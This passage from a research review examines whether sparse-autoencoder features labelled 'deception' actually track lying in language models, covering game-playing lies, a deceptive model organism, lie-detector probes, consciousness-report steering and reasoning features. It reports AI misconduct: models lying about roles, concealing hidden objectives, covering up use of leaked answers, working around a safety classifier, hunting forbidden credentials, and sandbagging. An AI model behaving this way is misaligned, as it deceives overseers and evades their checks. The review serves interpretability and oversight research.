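The models also lied when the researchers renamed the parties. In a version with Truthers and Liars, Qwen2.5 72B led the Truthers and told the other players that it was a Liar. A real Liar could have truthfully used the same words, so a feature can identify the lie only if it responds to the mismatch between the model's role and its claim.

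### Inactive features in Gemma, ineffective ones in Llama

For Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders, and searched the feature labels for words like "deception" and "dishonesty". The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature, whose label referred to secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

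The secrecy feature isn't clearly a success either, because the prompt is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, and the feature could be just as active while an honest player is speaking. The researchers list additional control conditions as future work.

They also tested the Gemma features on transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker who traded on inside information and hid this from its manager. GPT-4 wrote those lies, so Gemma was only reading them. A feature that stays inactive on these transcripts has failed to detect another model's lie, which is a different failure from staying inactive while Gemma itself lies.

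For Llama 3.3 70B, the team used Goodfire's steering dashboard, whose settings run from −1 to +1, and a version of the game about snails and slugs. They tried more than 100 features. The model was the leader of the slugs, and it still claimed to be a snail when they set "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme. Turning a single deception feature all the way down never stopped the lie, though turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

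The banana test shows that the dashboard works, but it is a much easier test. A banana feature promotes a small set of words, and pushing against it makes those words less likely. Lying has no such set of words, because whether a sentence is a lie depends on the speaker. "I am a Snail" is a lie when a slug says it, but not when a snail does. A fairer comparison would use a feature already known to change a model's decisions, such as whether it refuses a request.

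Turning down a feature may also do nothing if the feature is already inactive. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe −1 as complete suppression. If this means setting the feature's strength to zero, it would not change an inactive feature. They conclude that deception features were seldom active during the lies in both Llama and Gemma, so many of their attempts to suppress deception might have had no effect.

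The appendix describes three exceptions to the overall result:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became badly incoherent.
- Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in prompts where it otherwise didn't.

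The last of these has the same label as the feature that scored 838 for the defecting agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is some evidence that a feature with a deception label can promote lying, which matters for experiments that use such features to interpret a model's reports of experience. A keyword search can easily miss features like the one about linking words, because nobody looking for honesty would think to search for linking words.

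### Trading on inside information

DeLeeuw and colleagues found a clearer pattern in a second task, where they didn't select features by label. They wrote 149 prompts that gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the chance to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses into trades, responses that identified the trade without making it, and refusals, which were the majority. They then ranked each feature by the difference between its average activation for trades and for refusals:

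|mean(trade) − mean(refusal)|

On a two-dimensional map of the features' activity, trades and refusals formed separate clusters. This happened with two different sparse autoencoders, one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one for a 70-billion-parameter model. The top features in the smaller model had these labels:

- "Quantity fields in structured data"
- "Securities market regulation"
- "Financial trading transactions"
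- "Trade execution code patterns"

None of these features is about deception. They may only reflect what the responses contain, since an order to buy shares has a quantity field and a refusal is likely to mention regulations. The prompts could also contribute, because the researchers built them from different combinations of phrases, some of which probably made a trade more likely.

More importantly, making an illegal trade is different from lying about it. In the original stockbroker experiment, the agent deceived its manager when it reported to them, but an agent could also make an illegal trade and then admit to it. The separation shows that the features contain information about whether the model traded. To find features for lying, the researchers would have to hold the trade fixed and compare honest reports with dishonest ones.

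### Concealment and confession

Searching for features by contrast can also produce false positives, because it tests so many features. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, about 65 would pass a one-in-a-thousand significance test by chance if all of them were active enough to test. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For a threshold of 0.05, this gives 0.05/65,536, or about 0.00000076.

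In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend reports 43 features that passed this stricter test. A model organism is a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. This one is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that exploits biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training) and hides that it does so. Hoffend compared 3,573 pairs of replies to the same prompts, in which one reply conceals this objective and the other confesses it. The 43 features were consistently more active on the concealing replies.

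One feature, number 53054, was most active on replies that praise the question and then avoid it. Another, number 6725, was most active on stock phrases about being an AI model designed to help. Both are familiar ways to dodge a question, but an honest model also uses them, and could start a reply with "That's an excellent question" before confessing fully.

Hoffend fed the model existing replies, without the question, rather than having it write them during the experiment, and averaged the activations over each reply. The results are therefore about features that are active while the model reads a concealing reply.

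Comparing the organism with the original Llama helps show how much of the effect comes from the text alone. The follow-up also tracked four features through three stages of training. The model first trained on documents about the biases, then learned to exploit them, and finally learned to resist questioning. The table gives each feature's average activation on concealing replies minus its average on confessions.

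| Feature | Original Llama | After the documents | After learning to exploit | After learning to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 (praise, then deflection) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock phrases about being an AI) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that the two deflection features appear only after the final stage. This is roughly true of feature 6725. But feature 53054 already showed half its final difference in the original Llama, and that half disappeared and later returned. The original Llama had no hidden objective to conceal, so that half must come from the wording of the replies. Feature 57634 distinguished the replies better before the training than after.

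Feature 33404 is the most interesting of the four because it was absent in the original model and strongest just after the model learned about the biases. Hoffend suggests it might be a crude signal to hide something. It could also represent the topic of reward models, and steering with it would help distinguish the two explanations. Hoffend reports no steering experiments and describes the findings as correlations.

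The difference between concealment and confession disappeared when Hoffend averaged over the whole conversation. This may be partly because the averaging came before the encoding. Suppose a reply takes up 100 tokens of a 1,000-token conversation, and a feature's input averages 3 on the reply and 0 elsewhere. If the encoder subtracts 1, the feature has a strength of 2 on the reply alone. Over the whole conversation, the input averages 0.3, so subtracting 1 takes it below zero and the feature looks inactive. Most researchers avoid this by encoding each token separately and averaging afterwards.

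Hoffend also treated the replies as independent samples, although they came in pairs, two to each prompt. Ignoring what paired replies have in common probably made the test too strict, so it is more likely to have missed real differences than to have found false ones.

### Instructions to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models judge factual statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". One prompt told the model that it was honest and should assess the statement correctly, another that it was dishonest and should assess it incorrectly, and a neutral prompt mentioned neither. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time under the honest prompt and 10% under the dishonest one. Mistral 7B, by contrast, was still right 92% of the time under the dishonest prompt.

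The researchers recorded Llama's features at the last token before the answer. The averages for the honest and neutral prompts were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means two lists of numbers point in the same direction). The dishonest prompt produced a much bigger shift, mostly between layers 10 and 16. Some features were active mainly under one type of prompt. For example, one at layer 16 was active almost exclusively under the honest prompt, while one at layer 32 was active under the dishonest prompt and largely inactive under the honest one.

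These features could represent deception, but the prompts also differ in words like "dishonest" and "incorrectly", and they give the model different tasks. A feature for giving the opposite answer would behave the same way. Long and colleagues could test this with a prompt that openly sets up a game of opposites, in which "False" means the statement is true. Nobody is deceived in this game, so a deception feature should be inactive.

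The existing data may already contain some of the necessary evidence. Llama answered about 30% of a harder set of general claims correctly even under the dishonest prompt. Comparing those trials with the ones where it lied would hold the instruction constant. The comparison should include only claims that Llama judges correctly under the honest prompt, because otherwise some correct answers will be attempted lies about claims it misjudged. If the "deception" features were equally active on both kinds of trial, they would be tracking the instruction.

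Long and colleagues did not test whether any of the features cause the lies. They also studied the chat version of Llama using a dictionary trained on the base version, so some features may have changed meaning.

### Why a deception feature might stay inactive

The simplest explanation for the Secret Agenda result is that the labels are wrong. A feature that is active on news about misinformation can easily get a label containing "misinformation" without having much to do with lying.

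Even an accurately labeled deception feature may respond to stories about deception and not to the act of lying. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that knowing about lies is different from telling them. Such a feature might not respond to a lie such as "I am a Liberal," an ordinary sentence with none of the vocabulary of a story about betrayal.

Alternatively, the model might represent deception with many features that each have a small effect. Turning down one at a time would then change little. Similarly, no single feature has been shown to control generosity in the Dictator Game. Suppressing three features in Secret Agenda occasionally stopped the lie, which fits this explanation. But it also made the model less coherent, so it is hard to know whether the model had become honest or just worse at the game.

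The experiment also lacked an adequate comparison with truthful play, so we can't tell whether the active features are related to lying. The obvious control, making the model a real Liberal and letting it truthfully say "I am a Liberal", changes both the model's role and the truth of the claim. A proper test therefore needs all four combinations of role and claim. The strengths below are invented.

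| Role | Claim | True? | Feature for the Leader's role | Feature for the word "Liberal" | Feature for lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Liberal | No | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Liberal | Liberal | Yes | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Leader | Leader | Yes | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Liberal | Leader | No | 2 | 1 | 4 |

If we compare only the lying Leader with the truthful Liberal, the role feature differs by 4 and the lying feature by 3, so the role feature looks like the better lie detector. Averaging the two false claims and subtracting the average of the two true ones fixes this:

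- role: (6 + 2)/2 − (2 + 6)/2 = 0
- word: (5 + 1)/2 − (5 + 1)/2 = 0
- lying: (4 + 4)/2 − (1 + 1)/2 = 3

The hard part is getting a Liberal to claim to be the Leader. An experimenter could write the claim for the model, but then the model would be reading a lie it hadn't chosen to tell. It would be better to change the rules so that Liberals gain something by posing as the Leader.

### Training a detector on the model's own lies

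Detectors trained directly on lies also have difficulty with new kinds of lie, so labels are not the only possible source of trouble. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, collected lies that models told on their own in 12 settings. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for second answers that contradicted the first. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases, and its review changed about a quarter of the labels.

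Researchers trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, and measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a random lie gets a higher score than a random truthful answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training.

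The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like. A detector trained on models denying that they could do tasks with text characters also worked well on models pretending to be bad at chess, since in both cases the model claims it can't do something. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on roleplay.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, each of which would also make a deception feature harder to find. First, a model may not have access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, models chose an option because it had a star next to it, then gave reasons that never mentioned the star. This could be confabulation, in which case there is no hidden knowledge for a feature to represent. Second, some lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with a user out of habit. Third, a model playing a company spokesperson may temporarily hold the spokesperson's beliefs,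 so its statement contradicts what it says elsewhere but not what it believes at the time.

Lies may still be detectable despite these results. Qwen3 235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with only a prompt, and models did better when judging a transcript of "the AI" than when answering for themselves. The trained detectors in the study answer in words, so the study doesn't rule out a feature that works where they fail.

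In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on model activations and tested them on different kinds of lie. The table gives AUROC for a standard linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1 at two depths, next to an optimistic upper bound from a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on. The comparison isn't exact because the upper bound uses activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

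| What the model lies about | Probe, 20% of the way through the model | Probe, 66% of the way through | Upper bound, 66% of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is, such as claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question about a hazardous topic | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

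A score of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, and means the probe gave the honest answer a higher deception score 87% of the time. One possible reason is that denying hazardous knowledge reads like a cautious refusal, so a probe that had learned to associate caution with honesty would score the denial as less deceptive than the honest answer.

On Gemma 2 27B, probes trained on sparse autoencoder features performed about as well as probes trained on ordinary activations. The features therefore held about as much usable information about deception as the activations did, which makes it less likely that sparse autoencoders miss deception. But using features did not make the lies easier to detect, although Moustafa and colleagues had expected it to.

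### How Anthropic used deception features on Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have more direct access to their own models, and at least one, Anthropic, has used deception features to search training transcripts for misbehaviour. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), a report on the model's behaviour and risks, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used contrastive prompts to find features for deception, unsafe behaviour and other concepts.

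The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. These later steps are essential because even 50 unrelated features, each with a 1% threshold, would together flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts.

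In one episode, an early version of the model was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It accidentally wrote too broad a search, which returned the answer. It submitted the answer without disclosing this, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look less suspicious. No worrying features were active during the accidental search. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active during the cover-up.

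This is better evidence than the Secret Agenda game provides, because the innocent search in the same transcript gives a comparison. However, the model was also writing out its reasoning about how to avoid looking suspicious, so the features could have been responding to those words.

Another episode avoids this problem. After a safety classifier blocked the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting in a script, the model wrote a workaround that left the setting for the user to add. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. However, a tool that describes activations in sentences suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic interpreted the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

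The card's summary is less careful, stating that features for concealment and manipulation indicate that early versions of the model were "aware their actions were deceptive". That may be true of the database episode, where several kinds of evidence agree, but the permissions episode shows that such features can be active without that awareness.

In one transcript, where the model was searching for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have, steering a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in either direction reduced the searching. Turning the feature up made the model stop and refuse more often. With the feature turned down, the model no longer considered the idea and did the task in the ordinary way. In other cases, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a larger increase made it less common. Anthropic thinks that these features represent both the forbidden act and its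 badness, so a small increase makes the model consider the act and a large one makes it refuse.

The credential hunting is a real example of the cancellation that can hide an effect from δ, the measure in the Prisoner's Dilemma study. Secret Agenda could also have missed a deception feature with this double role if the useful setting was between −1 and +1.

Tests of deception features also need random features as a comparison. When Anthropic turned down features related to Claude Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour became slightly more common. Turning down random features had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the change came simply from disturbing the model.

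## Deception features and a model's reports of experience

Turning down deception features did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying about its role in a game. In another experiment on the same model, turning down features with similar labels made it much more likely to say that it was conscious. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) suggest that models may therefore be insincere when they deny having experiences. Their argument depends on the features representing deception or role-play, as labeled, and the evidence for that is fairly weak.

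### The self-referential prompt

The researchers, from the company AE Studio, began with seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They prompted each model to "focus on any focus itself", to stay with the present state, and to keep feeding its output back into its input. The prompt didn't mention consciousness. After the model replied, they asked it what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was at that point, and another language model judged whether the answer reported one.

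They also ran three controls, in which they asked the models for a history of the Roman Empire, asked them for ideas about consciousness, or gave them only the final question. With 50 trials per condition, the models reported an experience in 66 to 100% of trials after the self-referential prompt. Six of the seven almost never did so in the controls. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which reported one in 82% of trials after writing about Rome and in every trial with the question alone.

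Only the self-referential prompt tells the model to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", so it differs from the controls in more than self-reference. The standard denial ("As an AI language model, I do not have...") is close to such an explanation, so this instruction alone could discourage it. Adding the same instruction to the Roman history prompt would show how much of the effect comes from the instruction.

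### Six features, turned up and down

Berg and colleagues ran the steering experiment on Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's steering service. In *More Truthful AIs Report Conscious Experience*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Berg said the team had found more features than it used and picked six that seemed clearly related to deception or role-play. Berg also called the automatic labels "slightly noisy".

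After the self-referential prompt, the researchers asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment, and told it to be as honest and direct as it could. They set each feature to strengths from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten runs at each setting. On a web page about the study, Berg and colleagues give the share of runs in which the model said yes:

| Feature label | −0.6 | −0.3 | Unsteered | +0.3 | +0.6 |
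|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100% | 90% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
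| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing four of the six features brought the answers close to 100% yes, though the paper reports this for all six. The other two, which have the plainest deception labels, peaked at 70% and 80% (the 80% came at −0.5), while the two features about the assistant's own role-play reached 100%. Ten runs are too few to be sure of the difference, but the pattern fits poorly with the idea that deception is what the features have in common.

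The headline result comes from steering with several features at once. In each trial, the researchers picked two to four of the features at random and set them all between −0.6 and −0.4, or all between +0.4 and +0.6. The model said yes in 96% of the 50 trials with the features turned down, and in 16% of the 50 with them turned up. The test statistic is the difference between these rates divided by its standard error, using the average rate of 56%:

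z = (0.96 − 0.16) / √(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 8.06

The paper labels this number t in one caption, but it comes from the same test. A value this large rules out chance as the reason the two settings differ, but it is not evidence of what the features mean.

Turning the features down raised the rate by 66 points from the unsteered 30%, while turning them up lowered it by only 14. The 30% seems to come from ten runs, and three yeses in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The evidence that suppression raises the rate is therefore solid, but it is less certain that amplification lowers it.

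The researchers repeated the steering with the three control prompts, in 20 trials per condition, and got no reports of experience in either direction. They conclude that the features matter only when the model is in a self-referential state. A simpler possibility is that steering changes the odds of a yes by the same factor after every prompt, but the effect is visible only where the model was already undecided. After the self-referential prompt, suppression multiplied those odds by 56, from 3:7 to 24:1. If the chance of a yes after a control prompt was 1 in 10,000, the same multiplication would raise it to about 0.6%, and 20 trials would most likely contain no yes.

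### Truthfulness on factual questions

Nobody knows the right answer to the consciousness question, so Berg and colleagues also tested the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up. Turning the features down produced more truthful answers in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may belong to a general "honesty axis".

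This is the best evidence for their reading, because it uses questions with known answers. But the paper gives no score for the unsteered model. If that score was 60%, steering in either direction made the model less truthful, and suppression only did less harm. The judging model also had to label each answer "truthful" or "deceptive", so an honest mistake counted as deception. A model with its role-play features turned up might also repeat a myth because it is answering as a character who believes it.

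Steering a model away from a deception direction doesn't always make it more honest. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports steering a language model with deception directions taken from its responses, including one from cases where the model had deceived without being told to. Subtracting that direction at a strength of 0.5 lowered the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 2.3, but at a strength of 1 the score rose to 20.4, although the text was still coherent. Six random directions at a strength of 1 gave scores between 4.1 and 10.5, so the increase was larger than a random disturbance would explain.

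### What the labels decide

Berg and colleagues reason that if models were role-playing when they claimed to have experiences, turning up role-play features should produce more of these claims. Doing so produced fewer, so the models may instead be role-playing when they deny having experiences. The argument has impressed people who usually doubt what models say about themselves. According to the podcast's introduction, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that lie detection of this kind was the only evidence he would accept as bearing on AI consciousness.

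The argument fails if the labels are wrong. Even *Claude and Performative Uncertainty*, an essay that uses the result to criticise how Anthropic trains Claude to talk about its own experience, allows that the deception features may be "just inaccurate".

With the deception features turned up, Llama described itself as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and called its words "a fabrication". The features may represent the topic of pretence, in which case turning them up could make the model write about pretence, just as turning up a banana feature makes it write about bananas. A model that calls itself a simulation is then counted as denying consciousness, whether or not it is being deceptive.

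The feature for "concealing artificial nature" is the hardest to reconcile with its label. If it controlled the behaviour it is named after, turning it up should make Llama hide that it is an AI and presumably claim to be conscious. Instead, Llama denied being conscious in all ten runs at +0.6. This result makes more sense if the feature represents the topic of being artificial.

Another candidate is the trained disclaimer that the model has no experiences. In the interview, Berg was "all but certain" that companies train their models to deny having experiences. That may be right, but a feature could control the disclaimer without representing it as a lie, because a model can learn to recite a sentence without believing the opposite.

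Berg and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the steering weakened the model's training in general. They applied the same steering to requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, with 20 trials for each. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average scores with the features turned down were between 1.00 and 1.35, so turning them down did not make the model produce forbidden content. Turning the features up raised the toxicity score to 2.05. Berg called this test "fairly basic", and it does not rule out weakened training, because refusals of violent requests may be too firm for this amount of steering to shift, and companies may train models to deny consciousness separately from training them to refuse harmful requests.

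In smaller models, refusing harmful requests and denying consciousness seem to be connected. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed the direction that makes models refuse harmful requests from three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models' ratings of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77 out of 10. But their ratings for natural objects also rose, from 2.26 to 4.33, their ratings for technology rose by almost as much, and they expressed more belief in the supernatural. These broader changes make the result hard to interpret as the models becoming more honest about themselves. The study shows that claims of consciousness can increase without anyone changing a feature labelled "deception". It doesn't show that Berg's six features are refusal features, because it used different models and a different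 intervention.

Some newer evidence favors the original reading. *The State of AI Consciousness Research*, a survey from August 2026, describes forthcoming work by Berg, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street in which two copies of Llama 3.3 70B talk to each other. Turning up features for sincerity led the copies into long exchanges about their own consciousness, while turning up features for sycophancy or agreeableness did not. This counts against the idea that the model's talk of consciousness is just sycophancy, but the sincerity features may be mislabelled too, since they could represent a heartfelt style of writing.

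The survey also leaves open the possibility that suppressing deception brings out a habit of claiming consciousness that the model learned from people. Berg and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a model might imitate human self-description without representing this as role-play, in which case role-play features would not be expected to activate. Almost everything written in the first person comes from a conscious author, so a model that stops presenting itself as an AI could easily start writing like a conscious author.

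### Questions that would separate the readings

A good control would ask the steered model about itself where the truth is known, or where the wording separates a claim of experience from a habit of saying yes. Here is what each reading predicts when the features are turned down after the self-referential prompt:

| What the features track | "Do you lack subjective experience?" | "Did you eat breakfast this morning?" |
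|---|---|---|
| Deception | No | No |
| Reluctance to agree | Yes | Yes |
| Trained disclaimers, or the role of an AI assistant | No | Yes, more often than without steering |

Asking the model whether it ate breakfast is more useful. A model that has become more honest should still say no, while one that has only stopped talking like an AI might say yes. Kim and colleagues' results suggest also asking it whether a thermostat is conscious. To test whether the deception features affect role-play in general, researchers could tell the model to play a lighthouse keeper, then turn the features down and see whether it stops playing the role.

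Berg and colleagues did not report any of these tests with the self-referential prompt. They also reported no steering with random features, the most basic control. *Can SAE Steering Reveal Sandbagging* shows why this control is needed. The researchers told the same Llama model to do badly on purpose on a test of hazardous knowledge, then steered it with 15 features from Goodfire's autoencoder to see whether its score would recover. A feature for Japanese emoticons helped, though they couldn't explain why, while one for accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect. A reader asked how well a random direction would have done, but the researchers hadn't tested one.

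No critic appears to have published the missing controls for the consciousness experiment either, but they are still possible. Although Goodfire has retired its steering service, according to a February 2026 notice in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the autoencoder is public, as *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* explains. Anyone with enough computing power could use it to steer with random features and measure how far the six features overlap with the model's refusal direction.

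### Why the same feature might not stop a lie

A feature also labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" failed to stop Llama from lying about its party in the Secret Agenda game. Both results can be right, but they are hard to reconcile with a single honesty axis that governs all of the model's output.

The simplest way to reconcile the two results is that the model could easily have answered either way about consciousness but was almost certain to lie in the game. Turning this feature down to −0.6 raised the rate of yes answers from 30% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by 5.4. Suppose the model would otherwise have lied in 99% of games. Dividing those odds by 5.4 would still leave it lying in 95% of them, and a handful of trials would not reveal the change. The 99% is an assumption, and the game's dashboard allowed the feature to be turned down further, to −1, but the model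 did have a strong incentive to lie. If this explanation is right, the feature could still represent deception.

Alternatively, the feature may affect how the model describes itself and have little to do with whether it deceives anyone. *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) found a similar difference between self-description and choices in the same model. Amplifying the three features whose labels best matched words like "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian" raised the model's score on a questionnaire about dark personality traits from 2.56 to 2.96 out of 5, but hardly changed its choices in 12 imagined situations. Three features found by comparing the model's answers under a dark persona and a kind one raised both the questionnaire score and the score for the imagined choices. Those choices are only ratings of what the model would do, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate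 self-description from behaviour.

Berg and Lulla also report that none of their features affected deception. A game in which the model could mislead another player provides weak evidence for this. Even telling the model to be "deeply Machiavellian" left its answers unchanged, so the game may not be able to detect a change. Two of the 12 situations, hiding a car's defect from a buyer and letting a colleague take the blame, are more informative. Steering, including with features for manipulation and for acting without consequences, left both at the lowest possible score. The Machiavellian prompt raised the average for all 12 to 4.83 out of 5, which is possible only if those two scores rose as well, so a prompt could make the model endorse deception in both situations.

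Third, the model might use different features for different kinds of deception, with one group for hiding what it is and another for winning a game. The denials might then be insincere even though the same features have no effect on a strategic lie. But success on TruthfulQA would then be weak evidence for the claim about consciousness, because the model's honesty about common myths might be separate from its honesty about itself.

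Researchers could test the first explanation by weakening the incentives in the game until the unsteered model lies about half the time, then turning the same features down by the same amount. If the model then lied much less often, the steering probably failed earlier because it was too weak to overcome the stronger incentives. If the model didn't lie much less often but still became more likely to call itself conscious, "deception" would be a poor name for what the features represent.

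## Two tests of a feature's name, on reasoning and on self-description

Calling a feature "deception" implies that it is active when deception is present and that turning it up or down changes how deceptive the model is. Either claim can be true without the other, so each needs its own test. Researchers have run a demanding activation test on features for reasoning and a demanding steering test on features for the way a model talks about itself. Both tests can be adapted to trust.

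### Candidate features for reasoning

Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, and several research groups have reported features that represent this reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such features track the reasoning or only the wording that tends to come with it.

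They found candidates by comparing reasoning text with ordinary web text. The reasoning text came from two datasets, one of worked solutions to hard maths problems and one of general questions answered step by step. They took 1,000 pieces of up to 64 tokens from each source, recorded each feature's highest strength in every piece, and ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / s

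Here, s is the pooled standard deviation. A feature that averages 6 on reasoning text and 4 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2, has a d of 1. The researchers kept the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and dataset. In the main experiments, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

The comparison is loose, because a maths solution differs from a web page in topic and style as well as in reasoning. Some earlier studies compared worked answers with direct answers, a closer comparison that might produce better candidates. The results also depended heavily on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, the two datasets' lists of 100 features shared only 11 to 32, although a feature for reasoning in general should be on both.

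### Setting features off with a few words

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted three of them into ordinary passages. They also tried inserting pairs and triples of neighbouring words. They tested eight ways of inserting text and kept the one that raised the feature's activation most, again measured by Cohen's d.

| Model | Features with a large increase (d of at least 0.8) | Features with any clear increase (d of at least 0.2) |
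|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 23–66% | 45–90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

The paper's headline figure of 45 to 90% includes every clear increase, even small ones. This is a harsh standard, because a real reasoning feature might respond slightly to "therefore", since the word is good evidence of reasoning. Large increases are harder to reconcile with a real reasoning feature. They were common in Gemma 3 and rare in Gemma 2, so single words explain the Gemma 2 candidates much less well.

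In one Gemma 3 dictionary, the candidates' average strength was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after a few words were inserted, and 558 on reasoning text, so the insertion closed 94% of the gap between the averages. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. In many passages, the inserted words had much less effect than real reasoning text does, which the average doesn't show.

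### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then took the features that the inserted words did not activate and had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. Gemini was given the passages that activated a feature most strongly, proposed a pattern the feature might follow, and wrote two kinds of text. Texts of the first kind had the pattern but no reasoning, and counted against the feature if they activated it at more than half its highest strength on reasoning text. Texts of the second kind paraphrased the reasoning, and counted against the feature if they activated it at less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini could make up to 50 attempts at each kind, and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each.

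The main experiments applied this search to 248 features, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Neither did any of another 117 features from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, even though the Gemma 2 candidates were less sensitive to single words.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B was strongly active on reasoning that began with phrases like "I needed to", and also on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple. Another was active on "separately" and "individually", including in a passage about wrapping plates. A third was active on a passage about someone stocking a break room "effectively" and "thoroughly", but inactive on a plain explanation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of her seven.

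These examples are good evidence that the features follow wording, but some of Gemini's other counterexamples are debatable. A passage about crossing a dangerous mountain pass is counted as containing no reasoning, though it works out what hikers must do to get across safely. One paraphrase of a text about multiplying 63 by 400 leaves out the calculation and says only that patterns make large multiplications easier. With 50 attempts, even a good feature might fail the test. Running the same search on a feature with a well-established meaning, such as one for Arabic script, would show how often such features fail.

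The search also tested features one at a time. As Ma and colleagues point out, a model could represent reasoning across many features, or have features that respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning.

### Why a word might win over a situation

Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty itself favours words. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation has two parts. A recurring cue, such as the word "wait", always lies along the same direction. The rest of the reasoning varies from one text to the next and is spread at random over many directions. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for every one of these directions, all at right angles. The strength that minimises the training loss for a component of size x is then

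|x| − λ/2, or zero if this is negative

The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every component, which barely affects a large one but reduces a small one to zero. For example, suppose λ is 0.4 and both parts have a typical length of 1.

| Part of the activation | Number of directions | Typical size in each direction | Share of squared length that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue | 1 | 1 | 64% |
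| The rest, if it varies little | 4 | 0.5 | about 50% |
| The rest, if it varies a lot | 100 | 0.1 | about 1% |

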